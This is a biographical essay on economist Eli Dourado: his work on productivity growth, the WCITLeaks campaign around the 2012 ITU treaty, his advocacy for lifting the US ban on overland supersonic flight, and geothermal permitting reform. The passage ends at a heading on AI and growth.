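# Eli Dourado: his career from George Mason economics to the Abundance Institute and after

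## Who is Eli Dourado, and how did he come to technology policy?

Eli Dourado is an American economist who works mainly on the slowdown in economic growth since about 1973 and what might reverse it. He has worked at three think tanks and an aircraft start-up, and he now directs investments at a foundation. His short biographies list these jobs in order but give almost no years, so some of the dates here come from things he published or said while he held each job.

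- By June 2012: research fellow, later senior research fellow, at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He also directed its Technology Policy Program.
- After Mercatus (years uncertain): head of global policy and communications at Boom Supersonic, a start-up that wants to build a supersonic airliner.
- After Boom (years uncertain): senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University.
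- By June 2024: chief economist at the Abundance Institute, the title he had on the podcast episode Undertone's *Eli Dourado* (2024).
- Since 2025: Head of Strategic Investments at the Astera Institute, a foundation that funds science and technology.

The date Dourado left Mercatus is the least certain of these. RePEc's *Eli Dourado*, an entry in an online index of economics research, lists papers he wrote for Mercatus in October 2016 and February 2018, and the later one may well have come out after he left. His start date at Astera is also uncertain. Astera Institute's *Leadership* page gives his title but no start date, and the year comes from an unsigned profile, YesPress' *Eli Dourado*. Some online entries are also out of date. RePEc still lists him in Utah, and his own website still lists him as chief economist at the Abundance Institute.

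### Total factor productivity and the Great Stagnation

On that website Dourado describes his work as "a sacred quest to increase the pace of American economic growth". The quantity he most wants to raise is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists find it by subtraction. They take the growth of output and remove the growth of capital and of labour, weighting each by its share of national income:

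TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, the capital stock by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, the extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and the extra labour for about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP growth, meaning people got more out of each machine and each hour. Economists use this remainder as a measure of technological progress, with some caution, because it also includes any errors in measuring the other terms.

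Dourado cites US total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 2.1 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and 0.17 percent a year after 2005. TFP would double in about 33 years at the earlier rate and about 408 years at the later one. Over a forty-year working life, it would rise by about 130 percent at the earlier rate and 7 percent at the later one.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason, named this long slow stretch the Great Stagnation in a short book of that name. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler*, Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, told Cowen that the book was the work that had made people in Silicon Valley notice him.

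Dourado adds that the slowdown has been very uneven. He points out that productivity did very well in making computers and badly in health care and construction, and that if aircraft speeds had kept rising at their old rate, passengers would now cross the Atlantic at Mach 4. He most wants to speed up energy, transport and health, and because governments regulate all three heavily, his interest in growth leads him to work on regulation. This reasoning belongs to his later career, since he started out working on the rules of the Internet.

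### George Mason and Mercatus

Dourado earned a BA in economics and political science from Furman University and a PhD in economics from George Mason, according to *Eli Dourado*, a profile by his former employer, the Mercatus Center. RePEc's volunteer-edited genealogy pages date the doctorate to 2016 and name Cowen as his advisor, but give no dissertation title. If the year is right, he had already spent at least four years at Mercatus when he finished the degree.

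Cowen was connected to Dourado's job as well as his doctorate. The Richmond Fed identifies Cowen as faculty director of Mercatus, which it describes as "free-market-oriented". The center relies on donations, and foundations tied to the industrialist Charles Koch have long been among its donors. Cowen's influence is easiest to see in the language of Dourado's stated mission, which accepts Cowen's diagnosis, including its starting date, and seeks a cure.

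The department also introduced him to public choice, the branch of economics that assumes politicians, officials and lobbies pursue their own interests. In 2015 he and Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, published "Public choice perspectives on intellectual property" in the journal *Public Choice*. The usual economic case for patents and copyright is that without them inventors and authors could not recover their costs. A public choice economist also asks who lobbied for the law in its present form and what they got.

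In 2012 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, credited intellectual property with 55 million American jobs, 46 percent of private employment. In *Articles by Eli Dourado*, on the group blog Technology Liberation Front, Dourado called the figure ridiculous to anyone who thinks about it for a minute, and he wrote a Mercatus paper with Ian Robinson disputing it. He was annoyed less by the Chamber than by the fact that a member of Congress had repeated the number in an op-ed without question. Counts of this kind tend to go wrong by including everyone who works in an industry that relies on patents, trademarks or copyright, when many of those people would have their jobs anyway.

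Cryptocurrency was another of his subjects. In *My State of the Net panel on Bitcoin*, Dourado (2015) discussed a comparison between Bitcoin and the early Internet. He wrote that governments had somehow got policy right in the mid-1990s and let the Internet grow, and he asked how they could do it again. By then he had spent three years on the same question in Internet policy.

### WCITLeaks

That work began with the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that set terms for how national telephone networks connect and charge one another. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 193 member states, had last revised the treaty in 1988. They planned to revise it again in Dubai in December 2012, at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT, pronounced "wicket"). Some governments wanted the new text to cover parts of the Internet.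 Outsiders could not tell how far these proposals went, because the ITU kept the drafts behind a password.

Protest was already under way. On 17 May 2012 a group of organisations and academics wrote to the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, to demand the documents. The digital-rights group EFF published the letter in *Civil Society Seeks Access to Planning Documents for Secret Negotiations* (2012). On 5 June Milton Mueller, a scholar of Internet governance, urged the US government to release TD 64, which gathered every proposal in one place. Jerry Brito, Dourado's colleague at Mercatus, read Mueller's post and remembered that he had once offered on Twitter to host such papers. He and Dourado built a site the same day in "a couple of hours", according to Brito's post for the Technology Liberation Front, *Today We're Launching WCITLeaks.org* (2012). Insiders could send in documents anonymously,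 and they would publish them.

The site went up on 6 June. Within hours it had a draft of the treaty with several options for each clause, some about the Internet, as Dourado recalled in *Behind closed doors at the UN's attempted "takeover of the Internet"* (2012), his long account for the technology site Ars Technica. The next day, a proposal arrived from ETNO, the lobby of Europe's big telecom companies, to apply the telephone's "sender-pays" rule to Internet traffic, so that whoever sends data would pay for its delivery. A few days later the site had the full compilation.

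Two weeks after WCITLeaks launched, Touré told a preparatory meeting in Geneva that he would make a recommendation on open access to the drafts. Dourado credits the site with this, and the timing fits, but Touré's *Opening Remarks* (2012) mention both the leak of TD 64 and a letter from civil society, and he gave the letter as the reason to consider the matter. He also complained that people with access to the proposals had distorted them "to the point of caricature". The ITU's council then rejected most of the idea and released a single document, which was already on WCITLeaks.

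The dispute continued in September, when Malcolm Johnson, who ran the ITU's standards bureau, blamed "paranoia" about an Internet takeover for crowding out the conference's real business, as the journalist Ermert (2012) reported in *ITU's Line Of Defence On WCIT*. Dourado had a fair answer to this kind of charge in *The new WCITLeaks*: the ITU was complaining of misinformation about documents that it kept secret.

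The leaked documents were real but probably not representative. According to Free Speech Debate's *The politics of transparency*, Dourado suspected that his sources uploaded only the most egregious proposals, because a mass release might bring diplomatic trouble. He also thought that some governments responded to the exposure by holding back their worst ideas. Russia waited until mid-November to submit an entire new article headed "Internet".

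### Twelve days in Dubai

Meanwhile, Dourado had started attending the State Department's public consultations on the treaty. He has said he got onto the US delegation "by merely expressing enough interest". He also joined the department's International Telecommunication Advisory Committee, according to his biography at The Conversation. This is what "State Department advisor" refers to in his later biographies. The government neither approved of nor condemned WCITLeaks, and he kept running the site while at the conference.

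The ITU had promised to work by consensus, and in June Touré had told delegates that "we will not vote on any issues". In practice, Dourado wrote, the plenary session sent each disputed clause to a committee, which sent it to a working group, which sent it to an ad hoc group. The ad hoc group failed to agree and sent the clause back up in square brackets. After five days, the United Arab Emirates announced a complete substitute treaty backed by several states, but did not produce the text.

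WCITLeaks obtained a copy around noon on Saturday 8 December and posted it. The draft bore the names of Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, Egypt and the Emirates, and it would have given governments control over Internet names and numbers, which ICANN, a private non-profit, manages. Delegates around Dourado had the link within minutes. By half past four an Egyptian delegate had tweeted that Egypt never supported the proposal, and on Sunday the ITU announced that the proposal had been withdrawn. Of everything the site did, this has the best claim to have changed the negotiation, but the effect was partial. The text turned up in the ITU's official document system days later, and Russia threatened to revive it.

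Late on Wednesday 12 December, the chairman, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the Emirates, asked delegates to raise their boards so that he could take the "feel of the room" on Resolution 3, a non-binding text that gave the ITU an "active and constructive role" in Internet governance. He declared a majority in favour but denied that it had been a vote. On Thursday the African group moved to add a right of member states to international telecommunication services. The proposal followed objections by Cuba and Sudan to US sanctions that cut them off from such services. Western delegates replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states. Iran called for a formal vote, and the amendment passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions, a count that Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, published that week. The chairman declared the treaty adopted. The US ambassador, Terry Kramer, announced that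 his country would not sign, and other countries followed. The next day 89 states signed and 55 did not.

In his *Statement from Dr Hamadoun I. Touré* (2012), Touré denied that any of this amounted to a takeover. He said that the treaty text had no provisions on the Internet, that its first article excluded content, and that the only text on the Internet was a non-binding resolution. The ITU's *New global telecoms treaty agreed in Dubai* (2012) added that this had been "one of the most open treaty-making conferences ever held", with webcasts of the plenary and the main committee. Touré was right about the wording. The treaty's closest provisions to the Internet are a clause on network security and another asking states to "endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages. Critics replied that spam is content whatever the first article says, and that the record of the talks would influence how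 governments read the text. The ITU's claim of openness is weaker, because Al-Ghanim had moved the decisive bargaining into a closed meeting.

### Did he derail a treaty?

Dourado lists "derailed an international treaty" among his achievements, next to having "spent too much time on Twitter", so he may be partly joking. Astera repeats the claim seriously and adds that he did it "as a State Department advisor".

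The claim is literally wrong, since the conference adopted the treaty. But only 46 percent of the ITU's members signed it, and most rich countries did not. The claim has to mean that Dourado helped cause that split.

The best evidence against him comes from Dourado himself, who wrote a week after the event that on the final evening most US allies still intended to sign and the core of the American delegation expected to be nearly alone. He called the result a "narrow escape" and thought it might have gone differently if the African group had not "overplayed its hand". Others who were in Dubai agree. A British delegate, commenting on Mueller's first post, wrote that the EU had come very close to signing and that the derailment was "self-inflicted". Robert McDowell of the US Federal Communications Commission said in NNSquad's *Why the UN's push to control the Internet isn't over* that Europe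 had backed most of the text until the late additions. The EU also gave the last-minute proposals and Iran's vote as its reasons, in an explanation that MediaLaws carried.

WCITLeaks was also one of several efforts before the conference. A review of the campaign in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal mentions the site once, along with Google's petition, Mozilla's campaign kit, the US House of Representatives and others. The European Parliament had passed a resolution against the changes in November, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time.

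Mueller's explanation of why the United States refused to sign the treaty leaves the most room for Dourado's influence, although Mueller, whose post had prompted the site, thought the refusal a blunder. In the Internet Governance Project's *ITU-phobia* (2012), he argued that the United States had kept nearly everything it disliked out of the treaty and then rejected it anyway. He blamed the quarrel over Resolution 3 and the resort to voting, and he thought an exaggerated fear of the ITU, a weak agency, lay behind both. He named Google's Vint Cerf, rather than Dourado, as a source of that fear. But if fear did the damage, the site surely added to it by circulating the most alarming drafts for six months, though nobody can measure how much.

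His official role adds little. On the ninth day he warned the delegation that improving a bad text might make it just acceptable to America's allies, leaving the United States isolated. His colleagues accepted the point but kept negotiating. Kramer, backed by the White House, made the decision not to sign. Soon afterwards, Dourado himself made a far smaller claim than the later one. He wrote in *WCITLeaks is ready for WTPF-13* that he and Brito had published dozens of documents, including some that even delegates had lacked, and had played "a constructive role".

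The evidence supports that account. Public Knowledge, a consumer group for technology policy, gave him an award in 2013 for creating the site. The ITU published all the preparatory papers for its next policy forum, in May 2013, and Dourado praised it for doing so. He served on further US delegations to UN conferences. At Mercatus he turned to drones, flying cars and supersonic aircraft, and in October 2016 he and Samuel Hammond published the paper on supersonic transport that preceded his move to Boom.

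## What did he do to bring back supersonic passenger flight?

From 2016 to at least 2023, Dourado argued against the ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States, first at Mercatus, then at Boom Supersonic and then at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed the ban in 1973. In *Make America Boom Again* (2016), Dourado and Hammond blamed it for the lack of any successor to Concorde, the British and French airliner that crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound until 2003. They wanted the FAA to limit noise instead of speed.

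### The ban and the missing business jets

In 1963 President Kennedy promised public money for an American rival to Concorde. The next year the FAA flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City to see how people would react to the noise. Residents heard up to eight booms a day for six months, until their anger ended the tests. The FAA still reported that an "overwhelming majority" felt they could learn to live with the booms. Congress cancelled the American airliner in 1971. A 1972 law required the FAA to control sonic booms but did not require a ban, and the FAA chose to impose one the following year. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA explained that it did so because researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

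Dourado and Hammond blamed Concorde's failure mainly on factors other than the ban. Concorde was heavy, burned a lot of fuel and had about 100 seats to fill at over $15,000 for a round trip in today's money, and airlines cancelled many orders after the 1973 oil crisis. They argued that the ban kept private companies from building something better.

Aircraft makers learn by building, so Dourado and his coauthor expected a supersonic industry to start with a small, expensive plane for rich customers and work up to airliners. The natural first product was a business jet, which costs less to develop than an airliner and makes a weaker boom because it is lighter. But business jets fly mostly over land, where supersonic flight was banned. The jet maker Gulfstream estimated that only 25 percent of small civil aircraft operations took place over water. In a survey, most business-jet operators put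 their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero with the ban in place and at 50 percent without it.

This explains well enough why nobody sells a supersonic business jet, but it is less informative about how many people would have bought one. The demand studies that Dourado and Hammond collected range from 180 aircraft in ten years to 600 in twenty, and several came from Gulfstream and Aerion, companies that hoped to build the planes. Dourado and Hammond also found it striking that productivity growth slowed in the year of the ban, though they conceded that aviation was too small a part of the economy to explain much of the slowdown.

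### Sonic booms and the 85 to 90 decibel limit

An aircraft creates pressure waves that spread at the speed of sound, or Mach 1. A plane flying faster than that outruns its waves, and those made at different moments pile up in a cone that trails behind it like the wake of a boat. Pressure rises where the plane widens and falls where it narrows. These changes merge on the way down, so the pressure at the ground usually jumps suddenly, falls below normal, then jumps back. A graph of the pressure over time looks like the letter N.

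The boom follows the plane for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it "breaks the sound barrier". The boom covers a strip of ground about one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of the plane's altitude.

Engineers measure the jump as a pressure or convert it to decibels:

decibels = 20 × log10(pressure in pascals ÷ 0.00002)

Concorde's boom raised the air pressure by 1.94 pounds per square foot (about 93 pascals), or 133 decibels. But most of a boom's energy is below 100 hertz, where people hear poorly. A-weighted decibels, written dB(A), account for this by giving less weight to frequencies the ear is less sensitive to. On that scale, Concorde's boom was about 105 dB(A).

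Dourado and Hammond proposed a noise limit of 85 to 90 dB(A) during the day and 65 to 70 dB(A) at night. They compared the daytime level to lawnmowers, motorcycles and kitchen blenders. They wanted a first limit that manufacturers could meet immediately, and thought the FAA could eventually lower the daytime limit to 70 to 75 dB(A).

They described 85 dB(A) as 100 times quieter than Concorde. That is true of the sound's power, but people tend to hear each 10-decibel drop as a halving of loudness, so it would sound about a quarter as loud. The lawnmower comparison also understates the disturbance, because a mower bothers one street, while the boom from a jet at 50,000 feet would be heard without warning across a strip some 50 miles wide.

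The authors replied that a boom is very short (Concorde's lasted half a second) and that designers can shape an aircraft so that the pressure rises more gradually and the boom sounds softer. In 2012 a NASA-funded team reported wind-tunnel models with booms as low as 79 decibels on the PLdB scale, which suits sudden noises better than dB(A). Nobody yet knows how people under a busy route would react to such booms several times a day. NASA built a research aircraft, the X-59, partly to find out, and in 2026 the FAA said it still lacked the data to name a tolerable level.

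Airport noise is a separate problem, because supersonic jets need engines that are louder at takeoff. Dourado and Hammond asked the FAA to hold new supersonic aircraft to Stage 3, the noise limit for ordinary jets already in service, rather than the stricter Stage 4 for new designs. They estimated that the choice between the two limits would change a supersonic plane's fuel use by about 20 percent.

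### Fuel, ozone and demand

Supersonic planes burn more fuel than ordinary ones. Dourado and Hammond answered that carbon fibre would make a new plane lighter than Concorde, and that modern engines could do without afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust for thrust. This shows that a new design should burn less fuel than Concorde, but travellers today choose between a supersonic plane and an ordinary airliner, and Dourado and Hammond gave no figure comparing those two. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight* (2023), Dourado himself wrote that any plane designed to make a quieter sonic boom would burn more fuel than a modern plane built along Concorde's lines.

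They had a better answer on the ozone layer. In the 1970s scientists feared that nitrogen oxides from high-flying jets would destroy it. NASA researchers later simulated 24 scenarios for a fleet of supersonic business jets, and in the most likely one the worst local loss of ozone was 0.038 percent. That result covers only small jets. The authors thought the risk from airliners was acceptable too, but they asked for more study of large planes, like the one Boom wants to build, at high altitude.

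Sceptics of the market pointed out that Boeing and Airbus, which know the business best, had not built a supersonic airliner. Dourado and Hammond replied that big manufacturers usually prefer to improve what they already sell and leave risky ideas to newcomers. By 2023 Dourado could add that premium travel across the oceans had more than doubled since Concorde retired. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, said in CSIS's *Reviving U.S. Commercial Supersonic Flight featuring Blake Scholl* (2025) that he expects transatlantic fares of about $5,000. He counts tens of millions of business-class passengers as possible customers.

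No airline has yet tested that price. When the FAA assessed the benefits of lifting the ban in 2026, it listed the routes, number of seats, fares and date of the first flights among the unknowns. The only benefit it could put a dollar value on was about $2.4 million in paperwork savings over five years.

### Working for Boom

The 2016 paper had named Boom among the start-ups with realistic plans, and Dourado, its lead author, joined the company within months. In *A new adventure*, a post on his website, he announced that he would start in mid-April as head of global policy and communications. He wrote that he had begun his supersonic work "last year", which dates his move from Mercatus to 2017. His job was to make the case for supersonic flight to policymakers and the public, from Washington and in foreign capitals. *Eli Dourado*, a speaker's page at the Washington think tank ITIF, shows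 that he ran Boom's office in the city and spoke on a panel about aviation policy in December 2018.

He had gone from recommending a policy to working for a company that stood to gain from it. He held the view before he had the job, which counts in his favour, and he announced the move openly. He also wrote that policy changes were "not strictly necessary" for Boom to succeed, presumably because its airliner could be profitable on ocean routes. Still, in anything he said about supersonic policy from 2017 until he left Boom, he was also making his employer's case. His 2023 article urging Congress to legalise supersonic flight does not mention that he had worked for Boom.

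He and Hammond had argued that the industry should begin with business jets and that Concorde's backers had gone wrong by starting with a big plane, but he was now working for Boom, which was starting with an airliner. Dourado later said this was a result of the ban, because a company that cannot sell business jets has to attempt the harder project first. Scholl agrees, and said in 2025 that supersonic travel should have begun with a private jet of five or ten seats.

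### The 2018 law and the talks at ICAO

Two changes in 2018 helped Boom. Since 2008 the FAA had said that supersonic aircraft would have to meet the same airport noise limits as other jets. The agency dropped that position in an internal legal memo. Congress then passed the FAA Reauthorization Act, which ordered the agency in Section 181 to write takeoff and landing noise rules for supersonic aircraft and to take the lead on standards abroad. If a manufacturer applied before those rules existed, the FAA had to write a rule for that aircraft alone. The act left the overland ban in place and called only for a report every two years on whether the FAA had enough data to repeal it.

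Dourado's job was to press for provisions like these, and the timing fits. But neither his 2023 account of them nor the FAA's describes how they got into the act, so we can only guess whether he influenced the text.

The international talks took longer. A group at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards most countries follow, had been working on supersonic noise since 2004. In 2016 Dourado and Hammond complained that the group still had no boom standard and urged the United States to go ahead alone. The FAA briefly did, proposing its own takeoff and landing noise limits in April 2020, but it then put that work aside to negotiate a common standard at ICAO.

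ICAO's environmental committee endorsed a takeoff and landing standard in February 2025. In mid-2026, the FAA said the standard was still under review and the ICAO Council had not adopted it. ICAO has set no limit for sonic booms in cruise and does not expect to have one before 2031.

Dourado's own part in the talks is undocumented. In 2023 he called the FAA the "global leader" in pushing for reasonable standards at ICAO and did not claim any credit himself. By then he was working for the Utah think tank rather than Boom, and the committee would not make its decision for nearly two more years. He may have helped shape Boom's position in the early rounds, but there is no basis for crediting him with the result.

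### Why he turned to Congress

In 2016 Dourado wanted the FAA to repeal the ban. In the 2023 article he said he had changed his mind and that Congress should act first. He no longer thought the agency was hostile, but he thought it was stuck, partly because of environmental law. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major decisions, and he expected the study of a repeal to stretch the process to five or ten years, with lawsuits certain to follow.

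The other difficulty was circular. The FAA normally sets noise limits by measuring recent aircraft and tightening the rule to the level they have reached, but there were no recent supersonic airliners to measure. Manufacturers would not spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a quiet design without knowing that they could fly it over land. If the FAA refused permission, they would have a plane that burned more fuel over the ocean than its louder competitors.

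Dourado drafted a one-sentence bill for Congress. It would make supersonic flight legal, until the FAA wrote its own standard, if the average boom directly under the plane in cruise stayed below 90 PLdB by day and 80 by night. He had switched to a scale for sudden noises, so these numbers do not convert directly into the 2016 ones. The limit would stop owners of old fighter jets from flying them at supersonic speeds and give manufacturers a target. The FAA could later lower it with little trouble, because an environmental review of a stricter noise rule is easy.

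He added a legal argument based on the statute's requirement that the FAA consider whether a noise rule is "economically reasonable". In 1970 the agency justified the planned ban with forecasts that 500 to 800 supersonic airliners would be flying by 1990 even if sonic booms were banned over land. Only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers, though a bad forecast does not by itself make a rule unlawful.

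### XB-1 and the draft repeal

Boom's test aircraft, XB-1, flew faster than sound in January 2025, the first American-made civilian jet to do so, according to FLYING's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* (2025). Scholl says it broke the sound barrier six times that year without an audible boom.

The method, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground (about 770 mph) than in the cold air at cruising height (about 660 mph). A sonic boom bends upward as it descends into air where sound travels faster. If the plane flies slower than the speed of sound at the ground, the boom turns back before reaching the ground. In still air, this lets a plane fly supersonic at between 660 and 770 mph, up to about Mach 1.17, without a boom at ground level. Boom's software uses weather data to calculate what speed and height will keep the boom off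 the ground.

This is much slower than Dourado had hoped. In 2017 he wrote that Boom's airliner could cross the country in about two hours. Scholl now says New York to San Francisco would take three and a half hours. He says the plane would fly up to 50 percent faster than today's airliners, but those fly at 550 to 600 mph, so the still-air window allows a gain of about 30 to 40 percent.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2025. The FAA missed it and published a proposed rule on 2 July 2026. The rule would let an operator fly supersonic over land after showing that its booms would produce no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Approved operators would no longer need permission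 for each set of test flights.

The FAA chose this figure because Mach cutoff can achieve it, and cited XB-1's flight of 10 February 2025 as one of the demonstrations. Louder booms remain illegal, even from planes with a low-boom shape, because the agency says it needs more research before allowing them.

Dourado's 2023 forecast was half right. He expected an environmental review to take years, but the FAA declared the rule exempt from review because it foresees no environmental effects from such a weak boom. As he predicted, a lack of quiet aircraft to measure held the agency back, and this is one reason the rule covers little beyond Mach cutoff. Lawsuits may still come. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental groups and noise campaigners were already signalling opposition.

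Meanwhile, the House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote on 24 March 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on 22 July. Both bills would make the FAA allow supersonic flight within a year if no boom reaches the ground. According to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*, the House bill would also cap takeoff and landing noise at the latest limits for ordinary jets. Dourado and Hammond had asked regulators not to impose those limits.

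In the latest reports, from August and September 2026, the bill was waiting for a full Senate vote and the rule was still a proposal. Public comments on the rule had closed on 17 August. The FAA said in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) that it aimed to finish both this rule and a second one, on takeoff and landing noise, by mid-2027. It does not expect a manufacturer to apply for certification until it has written the second rule.

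### How much was his doing?

The proposed rule follows the 2016 paper in replacing a speed limit with a noise limit without waiting for ICAO. Dourado has said that the paper "even circulated within the Department of Transportation", the FAA's parent department.

But the idea predated his work with Hammond. In 2001, a National Research Council committee called overland flight essential for supersonic business jets, and in 2011, FAA officials made a case for revisiting the ban at a public meeting. In its own summary of *Make America Boom Again*, the Mercatus Center says he and Hammond bring together the best existing arguments.

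The FAA says a president's order and flight tests by NASA and Boom led it to act when it did. Boom's tests came after Dourado had left the company. He deserves credit for setting out the case in detail nine years before the order, and probably for helping to keep officials' attention on it while he worked for Boom. Neither the FAA nor the House has adopted his most specific proposal, a noise limit that would let people on the ground hear a moderate boom.

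## What did he argue about growth and AI at his two later think tanks?

By late 2020 Dourado had left Boom and was writing for the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah. When the center announced his hiring, it said he would study "hard technology", meaning technology built in the physical world, and ways to build infrastructure faster.

Christopher Koopman ran the center at the time. Like Dourado, he had directed the Technology Policy Program at Mercatus, and he later became chief executive of the Abundance Institute, according to *Christopher Koopman*, a profile on the TEDAI conference website. By June 2024 Dourado had also moved from the center to the institute, and his subjects hardly changed. The institute says on its website that its aims include shaping policy "before emerging technologies go mainstream" and making the public more optimistic about them.

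### Geothermal energy

Besides supersonic flight, his most specific policy proposal in these years was about geothermal power, which makes electricity from underground heat. Conventional plants need hot water or steam in porous rock near the surface, which few places have. Geothermal supplies only 0.4 percent of American electricity, as Gallucci reported in *House passes bipartisan measures to speed geothermal energy projects*.

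In *The state of next-generation geothermal energy*, a 2021 survey, Dourado described several ways to get heat from ordinary hot rock. The one closest to existing practice, enhanced geothermal, uses techniques from shale drilling. Engineers drill two deep wells, crack the rock between them, and send water down one well and up the other. The cracks give the water a large hot surface to flow over.

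Closed-loop geothermal uses a sealed pipe instead. The pipe has much less surface to absorb heat, but the operator can fill it with something other than water. This helps because a fluid carries more energy above its critical temperature, which is 31°C for carbon dioxide and 374°C for water. Drilling deep enough to reach 374°C usually costs too much.

Dourado thought costs would fall as companies drilled more wells and learned from them, so he wanted them to start quickly. Much of the best American rock is under federal land. Drilling permits there fall under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires the same kind of slow environmental study that he later expected to delay a repeal of the supersonic ban.

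Section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 created a presumption that certain oil and gas wells need no environmental review, for example if the drilling disturbs less than 5 acres or the site had another well in the past five years. In *The biggest no-brainer in all of energy policy* (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2020), Dourado asked Congress to "create a Section 390 for geothermal". He thought it absurd to spend years on paperwork for an exploratory well that might find nothing. He also quoted Tim Latimer, head of the geothermal start-up Fervo, who said that regulators responded quickly to oil and gas companies but left geothermal applications unanswered for months.

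Dourado went further and claimed that without Section 390 the shale boom would have been "smothered in the cradle". That is hard to believe, because most American shale drilling is on private or state land, where the exemption makes no difference, and engineers in Texas had worked out the basic method before 2005. His case is stronger for geothermal, since more than 90 percent of the country's identified geothermal resources are under public land. Yet by 2021 he was calling policy "suboptimal but not a deal-breaker", because companies could start on private land. The Niskanen Center's *Next-generation geothermal power* (2026) supports this milder view, listing permitting among the industry's problems along with a lack of capital, power system limits and little experience of large projects.

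The Interior Department acted before Congress did. In *Adoption of Categorical Exclusions Under Section 109* (2024), it adopted exemptions that the Forest Service and the Navy already used for exploration. In January 2025 it added one for companies confirming a resource on land they have leased. According to the Federal Register (2026), another exemption, for exploration that disturbs up to 10 acres, took effect in April 2026. The 10-acre limit is twice the one in the oil and gas rule Dourado cited, but the exemption does not cover testing the resource or producing energy from it.

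On 2 June 2026 the House passed a package that would give geothermal developers the same exemption as oil and gas companies. The relevant bill, the U.S. Congress' *Streamlining Thermal Energy through Advanced Mechanisms Act*, would do this by amending Section 390, almost exactly as Dourado had asked. A Senate committee approved a geothermal package in July, as Acharya (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves geothermal, drilling bills*.

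President Trump then signed a much broader permitting law on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) shows that the Senate version had a section on geothermal leasing and permitting. Canary Media's *New permitting reform law could boost geothermal power plants* reported that the law will make exploration easier but that big barriers remain.

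Dourado was one of several people asking for this, and not the first. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory had studied such exemptions in *Geothermal Development and the Use of Categorical Exclusions Under NEPA* in 2014. The laboratory looked at 20 past reviews of geothermal projects, all of which had found no significant effect on the environment. The head of an industry group told The Quad Report, in an article carried by Energy Central, that an exemption for exploration had been "20 years in the making". The Institute for Progress' *Geothermal Energy Needs Permitting Reform* (2023) made the same request three years after Dourado's article.

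### Forecasts for the 2020s

At the end of 2020, in *Notes on technology in the 2020s*, Dourado proposed sustained total factor productivity growth of 2 percent a year as the test for the end of the Great Stagnation. He admitted that any cutoff is arbitrary, but this one is close to the average growth rate from 1947 to 1972.

He used utilization-adjusted TFP. In a recession, firms leave machines idle and keep some workers they do not fully need, so measured productivity falls even though their technology is no worse. The adjustment is meant to remove this effect, so that a recovery does not look like technological progress.

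He was also convinced that scientific breakthroughs cannot end the stagnation by themselves, because TFP rises only when people use new products on a large scale. His example was the gene-editing method CRISPR. The scientists who discovered it in 2012 won a Nobel Prize in 2020, but by then no regulator had approved a treatment that used it, and it had only made researchers more productive. He also noted that Moderna had designed its Covid vaccine by 13 January 2020, and that the steps after the science took the rest of the year.

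He expected the first CRISPR treatments within a few years, especially for genetic disorders, and regulators in Britain and the United States did approve one for sickle-cell disease in late 2023.

He was too optimistic about Boom, his former employer. He wrote that it would "legitimately fly a supersonic aircraft in 2021", but its XB-1 did not fly supersonic until January 2025.

Driverless cars have progressed roughly as he expected. When Waymo had a driverless fleet in Phoenix, he was "reasonably confident" that driverless cars would arrive at scale in the 2020s. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several large cities. But people still drive themselves on nearly all trips, so by his own standard the technology has not spread far enough to affect TFP much.

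Geothermal prices look like his worst miss. He reported that start-ups expected to sell power at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour with existing technology and at 2 cents with slightly better drilling, and that they talked of hundreds of gigawatts by 2030. Kiowa County Press' *Next-gen geothermal aims to greatly expand clean power* reports that two Stanford researchers calculated in 2024 that almost 90 percent of the United States could have enhanced geothermal power for less than 8 cents, and that the Department of Energy projects an average below 7 cents by 2030. The department expects at least 90 gigawatts by 2050. Dourado was passing on figures from companies trying to raise money, and he should have been more skeptical of them.

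Dourado has an open bet with the economist Robin Hanson, who gave him odds, that a person will set foot on Mars by the end of March 2030. The scenario he thought most likely requires a crewed launch by January 2029.

The essay has little on AI. Dourado thought that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, proved machine learning useful, but that most other uses so far were toys. His one sentence on GPT-3, an early large language model, was about its "fun demos". His section on information technology is mostly about custom chips, cryptocurrency and augmented-reality glasses.

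### Why AI might not raise growth

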